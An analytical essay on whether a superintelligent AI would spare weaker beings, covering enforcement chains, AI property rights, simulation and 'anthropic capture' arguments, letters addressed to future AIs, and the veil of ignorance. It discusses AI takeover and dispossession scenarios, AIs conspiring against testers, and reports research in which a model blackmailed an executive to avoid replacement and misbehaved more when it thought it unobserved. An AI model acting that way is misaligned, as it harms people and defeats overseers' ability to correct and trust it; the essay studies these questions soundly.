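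A superior that hates bullies would avoid most of these problems. It would punish B whether or not doing so served its own interest, and it would spare a gentle civilization even if it feared no one. A purely selfish B would then still have a reason for restraint, but the argument would depend on a stronger agent having a moral motive.

### The top of the chain

Suppose everyone knows that F is the strongest civilization there will ever be. F has nobody to fear, so it takes from E no matter how E has behaved. E therefore gains nothing from restraint and takes from D. D, C and B can all foresee this, so the norm collapses all the way down to A. Game theorists know this pattern from the chainstore paradox, in which a chain of shops wants to deter competitors by fighting the first few that enter its markets. The chain has no reason to fight in the last market, so it has none in the market before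 that, and so on back to the first. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* calls the result "the perverse unimportance of repetition".

This can happen even if no civilization is certain that it is the strongest. Suppose stronger civilizations think they are less likely to meet a superior, so that B puts the chance at 90%, C at 80%, and so on down to F at 50% and G at 40%. If they all know these figures, G will take, because 40% is below the threshold. F then knows that G will show no mercy, so F takes as well. The same reasoning applies to E, D, C and finally B, which takes even though it is 90% sure of meeting someone stronger.

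The norm is easier to sustain if civilizations can't tell how confident a newcomer will be. Δ is then at most the share of newcomers that are still worried enough to follow the norm. If B is 90% sure of meeting a superior, it has reason to follow the norm only if that share is at least 56%.

Uncertainty about one's place in the line can produce even more restraint. Suppose eleven civilizations will meet in turn. Ten of them will have to decide how to treat a weaker one, and nine of those ten will later meet someone stronger. A civilization with no idea which of the ten it is should put its chance of meeting a superior at 90%. All ten may then show restraint, including the last, which gains nothing from it. But a civilization with a full record of the past could count how many had come before it, and if it also knew that the line had eleven members, it would know whether it was last. The full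 record that the norm seems to need therefore preserves this uncertainty only if nobody knows how long the line is.

Gallice and Monzon (2019), in *Co-operation in Social Dilemmas Through Position Uncertainty*, proved a related result for a finite group of selfish players who decide one after another whether to contribute to a public good. Players don't know their position in the sequence but can see what some of their predecessors did. Each has a reason to contribute to get later players to do the same, and everyone may end up contributing. But in a laboratory test with a multi-player prisoner's dilemma, most subjects free-rode, and only around 30% behaved consistently with the predicted strategy.

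For the argument to keep protecting its subordinates, a superintelligence would have to remain unsure whether anyone stronger exists, and it would be unusually good at finding out. If it explored everything within its reach and found no one stronger, p would fall, and the argument would weaken just as its power over everyone else became complete.

### Super-cooperation and its critics

Some online writers on AI have proposed a much larger version of the chain, which they call super-cooperation. Any agent, however weak, can join an alliance by protecting agents weaker than itself, and can expect stronger members to protect it in return. They argue that the alliance is likely to have more members than any rival because it turns nobody away, so a rational agent that is unsure of its strength should want to join. On this view, agents could follow the alliance's rules before meeting any other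 member, by assuming that distant minds reason as they do.

An obvious alternative is an alliance of superintelligent machines that excludes human beings. Advocates of super-cooperation reply that if these machines can exclude everyone weaker than themselves, still stronger machines can exclude them in the same way. Only an agent at the top is safe from such exclusion, so protecting all the others requires a rule that covers every level of power. The reply works if power increases in many small steps, because any cutoff then looks arbitrary. It is weaker if one large gap separates human beings from every machine.

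Critics also ask how the alliance would enforce its rules between agents of wildly different power. Advocates answer in part that members would investigate one another's records and use cryptographic proofs. That might let members verify how the others have behaved, but it doesn't explain why the strongest would stay once they knew they didn't need the others. Another objection is that an alliance takes resources to form and maintain, and humanity's membership might never contribute enough to justify them. The advocates answer that protecting the weak would take little from the strong, since a superintelligence could leave people a small protected area and use nearly everything else as it pleased.

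The alliance also might not win. Suppose two civilizations start out equal, and one spends some of its resources on weaker allies while the other seizes whatever it can. The second may well be stronger when they meet. Advocates of super-cooperation acknowledge this danger and propose that the alliance concentrate on growth and defence first, with only small protected areas for its weaker members. That makes the alliance more likely to survive, but its weaker members get much less from it.

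In one exchange, lions stood for powerful agents and gazelles for weaker ones. A critic imagined the last gazelle dying, and doubted it would be much comforted that some alien might one day punish the lions. An advocate answered that there are dragons that can kill lions, so a rational lion would want powerful allies. The critic replied that the lion sees no dragons, only "a big empty universe", and that while some lions might believe in dragons anyway, the rest would eat more gazelles and have more cubs.

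The advocates' best answer is that not having seen a stronger agent is weak evidence that none will appear over the periods that matter to a superintelligence. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, and a machine that plans for billions of years cannot easily rule out an older rival it has not yet seen. This is a fair reason for a patient machine to keep p above zero. But the critics are right that it is little help in estimating Δ, because a rival that destroys every weaker machine it meets gives those machines no reason to spare agents weaker than themselves.

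*Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens that don't exist yet* proposes a public threat to fill this gap. An unaligned ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is one that does not share its makers' values. Humanity would broadcast what it knows about building aligned machines and promise that any aligned machine it managed to build would fight every alien machine that had betrayed its makers. Humanity's machine would also fight loyal machines whose makers had heard the promise and declined to make the same one. If enough civilizations joined in, an unaligned machine built on Earth would have reason to leave something for humans, in case it later met a machine carrying out the threat.

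Unlike C in the chain, these enforcers would often lose by carrying out their threat, since a war between superintelligences could destroy much of what both wanted. They would have to build the promise into their machines in a form that other machines could check.

The proposal also estimates which machine would win. A machine that expands in all directions at a steady speed controls resources roughly in proportion to the cube of its age. If the chance of victory is proportional to resources, a machine twice as old as its opponent has odds of 8 to 1. This is a problem for the plan, because aliens who learned from our message how to build their machine would have a young one when Earth's arrived. By the proposal's own account, the odds would then greatly favour Earth's machine, and our radio signals would be legible for only a few hundred light years, while the first meeting might be millions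 or billions of years away. A machine that discounts the future by one part in a million per year would value a benefit ten million years away at less than 0.005% of the same benefit today.

### A simulation with death and unequal power

An informal computer simulation gives the cooperative side some support. It uses a version of the repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, a two-player game. In any one round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this version, a player's points also serve as its power, so stronger and weaker players face different payoffs. A player whose points fall to zero dies. Any player that defects first against one with a clean record is publicly labeled an aggressor.

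Three of the strategies matter most. An Opportunist defects against weaker players and otherwise plays tit for tat, copying the other player's last move. An Enforcer also plays tit for tat, but opens by defecting against known aggressors. An Avenger never forgives a defection, and it attacks known aggressors even if their victims were strangers to it.

With Avengers present, the strategies that never attack first against a player with a clean record won if the game went on long enough. Without Avengers, a single Opportunist sometimes killed off everyone else, even when Enforcers were present. In the default setting of 150 players, about 25% of the 60 cooperative players survived to round 200, compared with fewer than 1% of the other 90. In a population of 50 Avengers and 50 Opportunists, about 25 Avengers survived on average and no Opportunists did.

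The result also held when alliances replaced the public label, so that attacking one player made enemies of all its allies. When players mistook the victim for the attacker half the time, opportunists won slightly more often and fewer cooperators survived, but the cooperative alliance still won most games.

These results fit the view that bullies do badly when bystanders punish them. However, the Avengers punish because they are programmed to, even when punishing hurts them, so the simulation cannot show that selfish agents would choose to punish. It also doesn't show that a dominant enforcer would have reason to hold back, because by definition no group is able to punish one. The rare games that a lone Opportunist won are closer to that situation. Cooperation is the better bet for a player that doesn't know whether it will be that Opportunist, but this reason to cooperate doesn't apply to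 a player that has already beaten everyone else.

Results without third-party punishment are less hopeful. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* describes evolutionary models of pairs who can respond only to each other. They play either the prisoner's dilemma or the snowdrift game, in which each player wants the other to do a shared job but would do it alone rather than leave it undone. In both games, players cooperated less when power was more unequal. The result of the more hopeful simulation therefore seems to depend mostly on bystanders, and a dominant enforcer would want to know how strong they are relative to the bully.

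### Law as protection for the strong

Powerful agents might also spare the weak because the laws that protect the weak also protect the powerful from each other. The economist Robin Hanson made this argument about robots in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009). A majority could in principle agree to rob or kill any small group, such as retired people, whom it could regard as useless. Hanson gives several reasons why this seldom happens. Organizing the attack takes effort, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. Having done it once, the majority could do it again more easily, and each member would have more reason to fear being in the next group. A targeted group that is well integrated into society will also hear of the plan early and can retaliate or suggest other victims.

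In this version of the argument, an AI that helps rob humans weakens a rule that it may need later. This matters even if whoever eventually robs the AI knows nothing about its record or doesn't judge it. Here Δ measures how much the precedent raises the AI's own risk of being robbed.

A simple calculation shows how strong the incentive would be. Suppose the AIs would divide human property in proportion to what each already owns. Let p be the chance that an AI will later belong to a vulnerable group itself, and Δ the increase in the risk that such a group loses everything. An AI that cares about its expected wealth, and would otherwise be safe, then gains by joining the robbery unless p × Δ is greater than the human share of all property. If people own 5% and p is 50%, the precedent must raise the risk by more than 10 percentage points. If people own half of everything, no precedent is frightening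 enough. People would thus be safer under this argument if they owned little. (The calculation leaves out the economic damage from the robbery, which would favour restraint.)

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* (2026) gives the fullest recent version of the argument. He proposes letting AIs with lasting goals earn wages and own property, so that they would lose out if they undermined property rights in general. His main example of a state abolishing property rights is war communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. In an interview, he said that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. The First World War and the Russian civil war account for some of this, as he partly acknowledges. The Bolsheviks were also taking property from people whose work the economy needed, while Assadi's argument is meant to protect people who no longer do useful work.

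Daniel Filan (2026) pressed Assadi on this difference in episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, objecting that AIs could agree to protect everyone who does useful work and dispossess everyone who does not. Assadi answered by describing three kinds of AI, A, B and C, in increasing order of ability. The A systems may be useful today, but they can expect better systems to replace them while they still own what they have earned. They would then be in the position humans are in now, so they have reason to oppose a rule that allows robbing the useless.

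That is the chain model again, with obsolescence in place of conquest. Filan raised the problem of the top link, since some AIs might be as good as AIs can get, or might upgrade themselves indefinitely. Assadi replied that the best AIs would still employ and trade with lesser ones. If the best AIs robbed human beings, the lesser ones might strike, demand higher wages or destroy their own data centres before anyone could seize them. This would stop the unravelling by giving the top AIs something to fear from the lesser ones, but only if they needed the lesser AIs' work. Filan pointed out that the top AIs could run more copies of themselves on the hardware they captured. Assadi thought that small, cheap systems might always be better suited to simple tasks, in which case the top AIs would have to replace any they destroyed.

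Another objection is that AIs may want law among themselves but leave humans out of it. If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?* argues that a farmer who takes eggs from a hen does not get a reputation as a thief, and that people never respected the property of dodos. If AIs see humans this way, one AI could rob them without giving other AIs reason to fear being robbed too. The same source suggests that AIs might inspect each other's minds or jointly build a successor they all trust, and humans could not take part in either arrangement as equals. A University of Oxford lecture announcement, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), goes further, suggesting that advanced AIs would have less reason than people to value law, since law helps people cope with bias, limited information and trouble coordinating.

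Assadi expects AIs to have coordination problems too. Even rational parties may hide what they can do or be unable to bind their future selves, and neural networks are hard to inspect. This is a reasonable case for some kind of law among AIs, but that law might not cover humans. A clear division between humans and AIs makes it easier for AIs to organize to rob humans, because each AI can guess which side the others will take. If no equally clear division separates one kind of AI from another, the AIs also have less reason to fear being robbed next.

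In *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), Hanson advises blurring that line by having people and robots live among each other and use the same institutions to keep the peace. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also recommend contract and property rights for AIs, but for a different reason. They expect both sides to gain from trade, so their proposal requires that humans have something to sell, but not that AIs fear a later superior.

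There is some historical evidence for both sides. Assadi argues that when the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokees and expelled them, other tribes it still had to deal with saw this and became less willing to trust its offers, which made later wars worse. He regards the British colonization of Tasmania as the most plausible case in which taking everything was rational for the conqueror. The colonists shared no legal system with the Aboriginal Tasmanians and found no authority among them to negotiate with. They killed many Aboriginal Tasmanians in a short war and then removed the few who remained. Assadi concludes that AIs are more likely to dispossess humans if a powerful, clearly separate society of AIs meets human society suddenly than if many kinds of AI join it gradually.

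## When someone stronger may already be watching

In the chain model, a stronger civilization has to arrive and then find out what happened before it came. A watcher that already controls the agent's surroundings can see how the agent treats its subordinates and respond at any time. If such a watcher exists, the agent only seems to be a dominant enforcer. In this setting, p in the basic inequality is the probability that the agent is wrong about being dominant now.

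The best-known reason to take that chance seriously is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument, in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), that at least one of three claims is true: (1) almost every civilization at humanity's stage dies out before it can simulate whole populations of people like its ancestors, (2) almost no civilization that can run such simulations chooses to, and (3) almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

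Bostrom argued near the end of the paper that the possibility of being simulated might affect how people behave. People in a simulation might build simulations of their own, so nobody could be sure that their own world was unsimulated. Everyone would have to consider that simulators might reward or punish them, perhaps on moral grounds. Even a civilization that nobody is simulating may therefore have a reason to behave ethically. Bostrom added that this gives everyone else more reason to do so, in a virtuous circle.

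The idea addresses the problem that unravelled the chain, because even the strongest civilization can no longer know that it has nobody to fear. But the argument works only if simulators treat civilizations according to how they behave. Simulators who behave ethically because they fear simulators of their own may well be kind to everyone in their care, including tyrants. In that case, conduct inside the simulation makes no difference to how anyone fares, and Δ is zero.

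### Anthropic capture

Bostrom applied the idea to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it "anthropic capture". The AI thinks it may be in a simulation, so it tries to behave in ways its simulators would reward. *Superintelligence 13*, part of an online reading guide to the book, lists this among the methods for limiting what an AI can do, alongside sealing the AI off from the world and setting tripwires that shut it down. The method doesn't require changing the AI's goals or running a simulation, as long as the AI thinks somebody might be running one. Bostrom expected it to work best on an AI whose goals take few resources to satisfy, because such an AI gains little from seizing the world and could lose everything by failing a test.

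*Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) proposes giving an AI the goal of following the lead of other AIs that may exist elsewhere in the multiverse, in the hope that some of them have values close to human ones. Forum posts often confuse this "Hail Mary" with anthropic capture, another of Bostrom's ideas, and describe it as alien superintelligences judging our AI. But the AI in the Hail Mary proposal would defer to the others because that would be its goal. The method requires programmers to install the right goal, while anthropic capture is supposed to restrain an AI after they have failed to do so.

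Some writers propose actually running the simulations. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, recounts a public promise Rolf Nelson made in 2007. If humanity built a friendly AI, Nelson would have it copy the rogue AI that might have emerged instead, run the copy in a simulation, and switch it off if it destroyed humanity there. A rogue AI in the real world could then never be sure it wasn't the copy.

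Donald Hobson objected to this kind of plan. Suppose an AI wants only to maximize the number of paperclips in the real world. Nothing it does inside a simulation matters to it, and it loses nothing if it is switched off there. It should therefore act as though its world is real, even if it thinks this is unlikely.

The most detailed version of the plan avoids this objection by offering the AI real resources. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, imagines that humanity solves AI alignment and spreads through space. Its descendants simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI, and watch what happens when an AI takes over. An AI that leaves people free on Earth, and alters itself so that it will never harm them, gets ten planets in the real universe. An AI that harms them, or that first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation,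 gets at best a server to run on.

Let q be the probability an AI assigns to being in one of these simulations. An AI that spares the Earth loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is simulated. Sparing the Earth is the better choice if 10q is greater than 1 − q, which means q must be above 1/11, or about 9%. If the reward were 100 planets, q would only have to be above about 1%, so the simulators could make up for an AI's doubts by offering a larger reward.

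The AI may give up more than a planet by leaving people alone if doing so slows its expansion. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach. But that is only about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, so a civilization that owned much of the universe could compensate the AI for the loss.

The harder part is q, the chance of being in a simulation whose owners specifically reward kindness to humans. The AI researcher Nate Soares saw no particular reason to expect this of them. Matolcsi answers that humanity's descendants are an obvious candidate for simulating Earth at this moment in its history, and that friendly descendants have at least as much reason to do it as unfriendly machines. But he concedes that an AI might think of so many possible simulators, with so many different aims, that it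 ignores them all.

### The Alpha Omega Theorem

*The Alpha Omega Theorem*, a 2017 forum post by a writer called Darklight, tries to get the same result without anyone promising anything. Alpha Omega is a superintelligence that already exists, and Beta Omega is the new one that people are trying to persuade. The theorem's weak form is that there is a nonzero chance a benevolent superintelligence already rules the universe, and its strong form is that this is more likely than not. Darklight then derives a "Friendliness Corollary" that it is futile for Beta Omega to pursue goals that conflict with Alpha Omega's, so it should align itself with Alpha Omega's goals as well as it can.

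Darklight supports the strong form with three assumptions. Another superintelligence probably exists, because it would be surprising if Beta Omega were the first anywhere. The older one is probably dominant, because it had a head start and may be running the simulation in which Beta Omega lives. It is also probably benevolent, in the limited sense that it has let humans exist when it could have removed them, presumably because they serve its purposes.

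The weak form, that something stronger may exist, is true but doesn't help Beta Omega decide which conduct is safe, because it doesn't establish what that agent would want. A superintelligence might want humanity treated well, but it might also want humanity gone or not care either way.

The strong form would be enough if it were true, but its third assumption fails. One reader pointed out that if humans exist because Alpha Omega wants them to, then by the same logic they are miserable because it wants that too, and Beta Omega should leave them miserable. Darklight replied that human life has been improving, and that the direction of change is a clue to what Alpha Omega wants. But history would look the same if the superintelligence were absent or indifferent. In most of the forecasts that worry Darklight, the improvement also ends with people building the machine that replaces them. If Alpha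 Omega had wanted that machine all along, it would have tolerated humans for just as long.

Another reader argued that if Alpha Omega will not reach Earth for billions of years, Beta Omega can do as it likes until then, and may value what it gains more than it fears the punishment.

### Letters to machines that do not exist yet

If a future AI will read what people write about AI, people can address it directly. Turchin wrote his *Message* mainly for what he calls a Young AI, one that has started to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. The letter collects about forty arguments for preserving humanity, and he guesses that publishing it raises humanity's chances of survival by roughly 1%.

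His central calculation multiplies three estimates: a 50% chance that the AI is in a simulation, a 10% chance that the simulation is testing its behaviour, and a 10% chance that the test is mainly about whether it harms its creators. The product is 0.5%. Looking after humanity would take less than a millionth of the AI's resources, so the expected benefit is at least 5,000 times what the AI would give up.

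In terms of the basic inequality, Turchin sets c at one millionth, p at 0.5%, and both Δ and L at 1. Such a small c is plausible for an AI that controls a galaxy. Setting Δ at 1 assumes that the testers are certain to switch off an AI that harms people and to spare one that doesn't.

A tester may also want more than good conduct. Turchin suggests that an AI that builds an improved successor will test it in simulation to learn whether its benevolence is unconditional, since only unconditional benevolence would rule out a later betrayal. He therefore expects the tester to deliberately leave only weak evidence that the successor is being tested. But such a tester is trying to detect exactly the kind of AI the argument is meant to persuade, one that treats the weak well because it fears the consequences of doing otherwise. If the tester can tell that an AI is kind only out of prudence, the AI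 gains nothing from its kindness.

James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller published a similar appeal in 2023, and Chakrabarti (2025) revised it, keeping some sections word for word. Besides the simulation test, Chakrabarti warns the AI that its makers may have hidden safeguards in parts of its mind that it cannot inspect, and that a rival AI loyal to humans may be in hiding. Unlike a simulator, both would be in the AI's own world, and the AI would have a fair idea of what its makers or the rival wanted. But it could also look for the safeguards and the rival, and the more it studied its own design and searched the Earth's computers, the less reason it would have to worry about either.

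The letter also suggests that aliens may be observing Earth. Since life is still here, they evidently do not object to it, but the AI does not know how they would react if it wiped life out. This argument is better than Darklight's inference because its only claim is that the present situation is known to be safe. However, it is a reason for caution about any large change, so it counts equally against building a fleet of starships or taking a planet apart. An AI that intends to do such things anyway has already accepted the risk of angering the aliens.

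Some advocates extend the argument to groups of AIs. An AI plotting a takeover with others cannot rule out that one of its accomplices works for the people running the test, so it should distrust every invitation to rebel. That might make conspiracies harder to organize, but it gives an AI that has already taken over no reason for restraint.

### Cosmic norms

Bostrom returned to the subject in more general terms in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). The "cosmic host" is whatever entity or set of entities has preferences that prevail at the largest scale, which might be simulators, galactic civilizations, superintelligences or gods. He thinks that such a host probably exists, partly because there are so many ways it could, and that it may have norms, as human societies do. Humans and the AIs they build would then have moral reasons to respect these norms, and also prudential ones,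 because what happens to them may depend on whether they comply.

Bostrom separates prudential reasons for following the norms from moral ones more carefully than most writers on the subject. To the extent that the reasons are prudential, he expects a superintelligence to comply whatever its character, and to work out what the norms require better than people would. But it may need to care about morality for its own sake to the extent that the reasons are moral. He also suspects that the host may judge how an agent reached its decision as well as what it decided, and remarks that "game theory may be morally suspect".

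The prudential reason holds only if the members of the host care what happens in places they do not control, agree with each other enough to have norms, and act on those norms in a way that affects the agent. The agent must also be able to discover the norms from a distance. Advanced civilizations might instead hide from each other, or have no interest in their neighbours.

Even if all of this holds, the norms may not protect the weak. Bostrom lists several ways the host might weigh its members' interests, one of which gives more votes to more powerful civilizations. A superintelligence that followed such a norm perfectly might owe a great deal to its superiors and almost nothing to humans. If the host cared only about itself, a superintelligence could satisfy it by following Carl Sagan's Tin Rule, which is to be good to those above and do as one likes to those below.

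### Watchers with opposite wishes

Suppose that there are two possible watchers. One will destroy the agent if it harms its subordinates, and the agent gives this watcher a probability of *a*. The other will destroy it if it spares them, and has a probability of *b*. Restraint protects the agent from the first watcher and exposes it to the second, so it pays only if

**c < (a − b) × L**

Let *a* be Turchin's 0.5%, let restraint cost one millionth of the agent's resources, and let L be everything the agent has.

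| Chance of the hostile watcher (*b*) | Net reduction in risk from restraint | Result for a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | Restraint is worth 5,000 times its cost |
| 0.49% | 0.01% | Restraint is worth 100 times its cost |
| 0.4999% | 0.0001% | The agent breaks even |
| 0.5% | 0 | Restraint costs a little and gains nothing |
| 0.51% | −0.01% | Harming the subordinates is much the safer choice |

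The argument works even if a friendly watcher is only slightly more likely than a hostile one, because the agent gives up so little by showing restraint. But if a hostile watcher is more likely, the agent has a reason to harm subordinates it would otherwise have left alone, and this reason can be far stronger than its interest in their atoms. Between the second row and the last, *b* changes by only two hundredths of a percentage point. Nobody can estimate the wishes of unknown simulators that precisely. Turchin's figure is the product of three guesses, any of which could be wrong by a factor of ten.

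An agent with no idea which watcher is likelier should treat *a* and *b* as equal, and then it keeps the millionth for itself. Advocates therefore need another reason for it to spare humanity. Turchin's is that extinction is permanent, so an AI that spares humanity can still destroy it later if it finds a reason to. This is a good reason to wait, and it requires no view about who is watching. But it lasts only until the AI has learned what it hoped to learn, and it does not help if the hostile watcher is impatient.

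Matolcsi's argument about humanity's descendants strengthens the case for expecting kindness to be rewarded, since people who care about their ancestors' fate have an obvious motive for rewarding those who treated them well. A comparable motive for rewarding cruelty is harder to think of, but not impossible. Readers of *The Alpha Omega Theorem* suggested that simulators might want to develop an AI that human moral arguments cannot sway. Bostrom describes a more systematic possibility. If failed attempts at alignment usually produce AIs with the same goal, and most members of the host began as such failures, they may prefer that humanity's attempt fail too, because it would produce another AI that shares their goal.

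A friendly watcher seems somewhat more likely than a hostile one. An indifferent watcher may be more likely than either, but it doesn't affect which choice is better for the agent, because it would treat the agent the same whatever the agent did.

### Small chances and enormous stakes

Arguments of this type resemble Pascal's wager, the argument that one should live as a believer because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. The usual objection is that some other god might punish that belief, which is the same problem as opposed watchers. Darklight replies that possible gods are not all equally likely, and that one could set the probability of each by the share of people who believe in it. But the number of believers reflects how religions have spread on Earth, so an AI would learn little from it about its simulators.

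A separate difficulty remains even if every watcher has the same wishes. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every way of ranking gambles has at least one of three unwelcome features. It may be reckless, giving up any sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize; timid, passing up an enormous prize to avoid the slightest extra risk; or intransitive, ranking A above B and B above C but not A above C. Greater intelligence doesn't let an agent escape this choice, so we can't tell whether an AI will accept a Pascalian argument just from knowing that it is superintelligent.

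A reckless AI would listen, but it would have to listen to everyone else as well. For example, Turchin also argues in his letter that the universe may need conscious observers to keep it from decaying, and he asks the AI to give such ideas a probability of only about 0.001. He then mentions a physics paper in which consciousness speeds up the decay instead. Anyone who can publish a text can add another threat, and if the AI took them all seriously, each new one it read could change what it did. Its designers, or the AI itself, would have good reason to remove this weakness.

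Turchin replies that the chance of being in a simulation is not tiny and may be above 50%. He is right that his argument is not purely Pascalian, because even his final figure of 0.5% is a risk large enough that people routinely insure against it. The Pascalian objection defeats the weak Alpha Omega Theorem, which relies only on a probability above zero. It is much weaker against Matolcsi's plan, which already requires the AI to think it reasonably likely that there are simulators who would reward it.

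### Watchers who do nothing, and agents who stop worrying

A watcher may want weaker agents to be treated well and still not act on that wish. Bostrom notes that the purpose of a simulation may require its owners not to interfere. He compares them to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm and could ensure it with a legal injection, but don't because they respect the child's autonomy. If simulators merely want to see what happens, they may record the destruction of humanity, end the run and start another. They might have ended the run at the same point even if humanity had survived.

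A tester who doesn't interfere during a simulation could still judge the AIs afterwards, and Bostrom mentions religious traditions in which God leaves people free in life and judges them later. The tester could, for example, release only the AIs that had behaved well. An AI that wants to act in the real world would value release highly, but it would need some reason to think its simulation could lead to it.

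The reason for restraint also disappears once the agent is sure that nobody is watching. Bostrom also acknowledges that some prudential reasons may depend on kinds of uncertainty that a better-informed successor would not share. An AI's p falls as it spreads across the galaxy, because it becomes harder to believe that anyone would devote the resources to simulating so large a world. It would also fall if the AI explored space and found nobody stronger.

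Matolcsi designed his rules around this problem. To earn the reward, the AI has to bind itself before it knows enough to tell whether its world is real. By the time it can be certain, it has lost the ability to harm people. The plan requires an AI that can take over the world and reliably rewrite its own goals, but cannot tell whether it is in a simulation. He argues that civilizations spanning much of a universe could deceive such a young AI and tamper with its senses and even its thoughts. That seems plausible, but it is less clear that an AI would bind itself permanently when it could behave well for now and keep its options open, although the rules deny it the reward if it keeps them open.

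Another way to keep an AI unsure whether someone stronger is watching is to make sure it can't check for a very long time. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes sending radio messages as far as the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, asking any aliens there to favour AIs that have treated their creators well. An AI on Earth would have to wait about five million years for the signal to arrive and a reply to return before it could treat silence as evidence that nobody there had heard. One reader doubted that aliens could detect or decode such a signal. An AI that shared these doubts would have reason to think nobody had heard without waiting for a reply.

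Researchers have found that current AI systems behave better when they suspect a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email, where it learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. When asked to consider first whether the situation was real, the model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was being evaluated. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence that the suspicion itself causes some of the improvement, since awareness of being evaluated made covert misbehaviour rarer and unawareness made it more common.

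These models have a good idea of what their testers want, because the same companies trained them, whereas an AI that wondered whether it was in a simulation would have to guess what its simulators wanted. The suspicion of being tested has also become very common. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That leaves very few cases that show how it behaves when it does not consider this.

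## Role reversal, the golden rule and the veil of ignorance

One argument is that a strong agent should show mercy because it might have been the weak one, and would then have wanted mercy. The argument doesn't depend on a stronger agent appearing later or on anyone watching. It can be interpreted in three ways, and only one gives a selfish agent a reason for restraint.

Suppose a girl is cutting a cake in two for herself and her brother. In one case, she imagines how he will feel if his piece is tiny. In another, she knows their mother will toss a coin to decide who gets which piece. In a third, she gets to choose first but is told to cut as if a coin toss would decide. If she is selfish and dislikes risk, she will cut evenly when the coin toss is real. Imagining her brother's disappointment won't make her do so, and neither will the instruction unless her mother enforces it.

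### Imagining the other side

The golden rule is usually taught as an exercise in imagining oneself in another's place. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* doubts that this is necessary, since people can also follow the rule by keeping to their society's conventions of reciprocity. It also distinguishes the familiar positive form from a negative "silver" form, which tells people not to do to others what they would not want done to them. The positive form goes beyond this restraint, toward benevolence.

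To be benevolent, an agent has to know its subordinates' interests, and it can learn them by imagining itself in their place. But a swindler also needs to see things from his victim's point of view, and an agent can understand exactly how much its subordinates suffer without caring.

Another difficulty is that people long understood the "others" in the rule as their peers, meaning members of their own class, gender, occupation or extended family, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Seneca's version and the Meta-Golden Rule explicitly extend it to inferiors. A superintelligence could faithfully follow the peers-only version and owe humans nothing under it.

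### Choosing without knowing one's place

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls each turned the idea of changing places into a method for choosing rules. In papers of 1953 and 1955, Harsanyi imagined someone who has an equal chance of being anyone in society, with that person's circumstances and tastes. He argued that this person would choose the arrangement with the highest average *utility*, a measure of how much people value their outcomes that also reflects their attitude to risk. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or social position. He argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible, a rule known as *maximin*.

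An experiment by Hörisch (2007), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, provides a simple case in which the two methods can disagree. One person holds 12 units and can transfer any number of them to another, who has none, but half of whatever changes hands is lost. Here are three of the possible rules:

| Rule for the stronger party | Stronger gets | Weaker gets | Average | Worst position |
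|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 12 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Give up 4 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Give up 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose a chooser has an equal chance of being either party. If every unit is worth the same to them, the best rule is to let the stronger party keep everything, because it has the highest average. That can change if extra units matter less to people who already have many. For example, if utility is the square root of the number of units, the three rules have average utilities of 1.73, 2.12 and 2.00, so Harsanyi's method selects the second rule, while maximin selects the third.

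Utilitarians usually object that only someone infinitely averse to risk would always follow maximin. It would choose a rule giving each party 4 units over one giving one party a million and the other 3.99. Rawls defended maximin for the choice behind his veil, not for every small gamble. He argued that the veil also hides the odds, so the choosers have no basis for calling the positions equally likely. They are also choosing the basic institutions they will live under permanently, and some of the possible outcomes would be intolerable.

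Impartiality therefore doesn't guarantee that the strong will spare the weak. In this example, one perfectly impartial chooser leaves the weaker party with nothing because helping it is wasteful.

The result also depends on whose positions count. If there is one ruler and a million subjects, a chooser with an equal chance of being anyone will care mostly about the subjects. But if a superintelligence runs a million copies of itself for every human being, and the copies have interests, the chooser will care mostly about the copies. Maximin protects a small group better if its members are the worst off.

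If an agent really doesn't know whether it will be strong or weak, and the rule it chooses will bind everyone, then even a selfish agent has a reason to protect the weak. In the basic inequality, a binding rule sets Δ, the difference that conduct makes, to 1, because whoever turns out to be weak gets exactly the treatment the rule prescribes. This reason doesn't apply to a dominant enforcer, because it already knows it is strong and no one can bind it.

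### Role reversal as a way of bargaining

In the two volumes of *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (1994 and 1998), the game theorist Ken Binmore argued that people use something like the veil of ignorance to settle everyday questions of fairness. He thought this habit may have grown out of sharing food as insurance against an unlucky hunt. It is useful because a repeated relationship usually has many equilibria, and the parties need some way to agree on one.

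Binmore's two parties, Adam and Eve, bargain as if a coin toss were about to decide which of them will be Adam and which Eve. No outside power enforces the result, so whoever dislikes it can ask for another toss.

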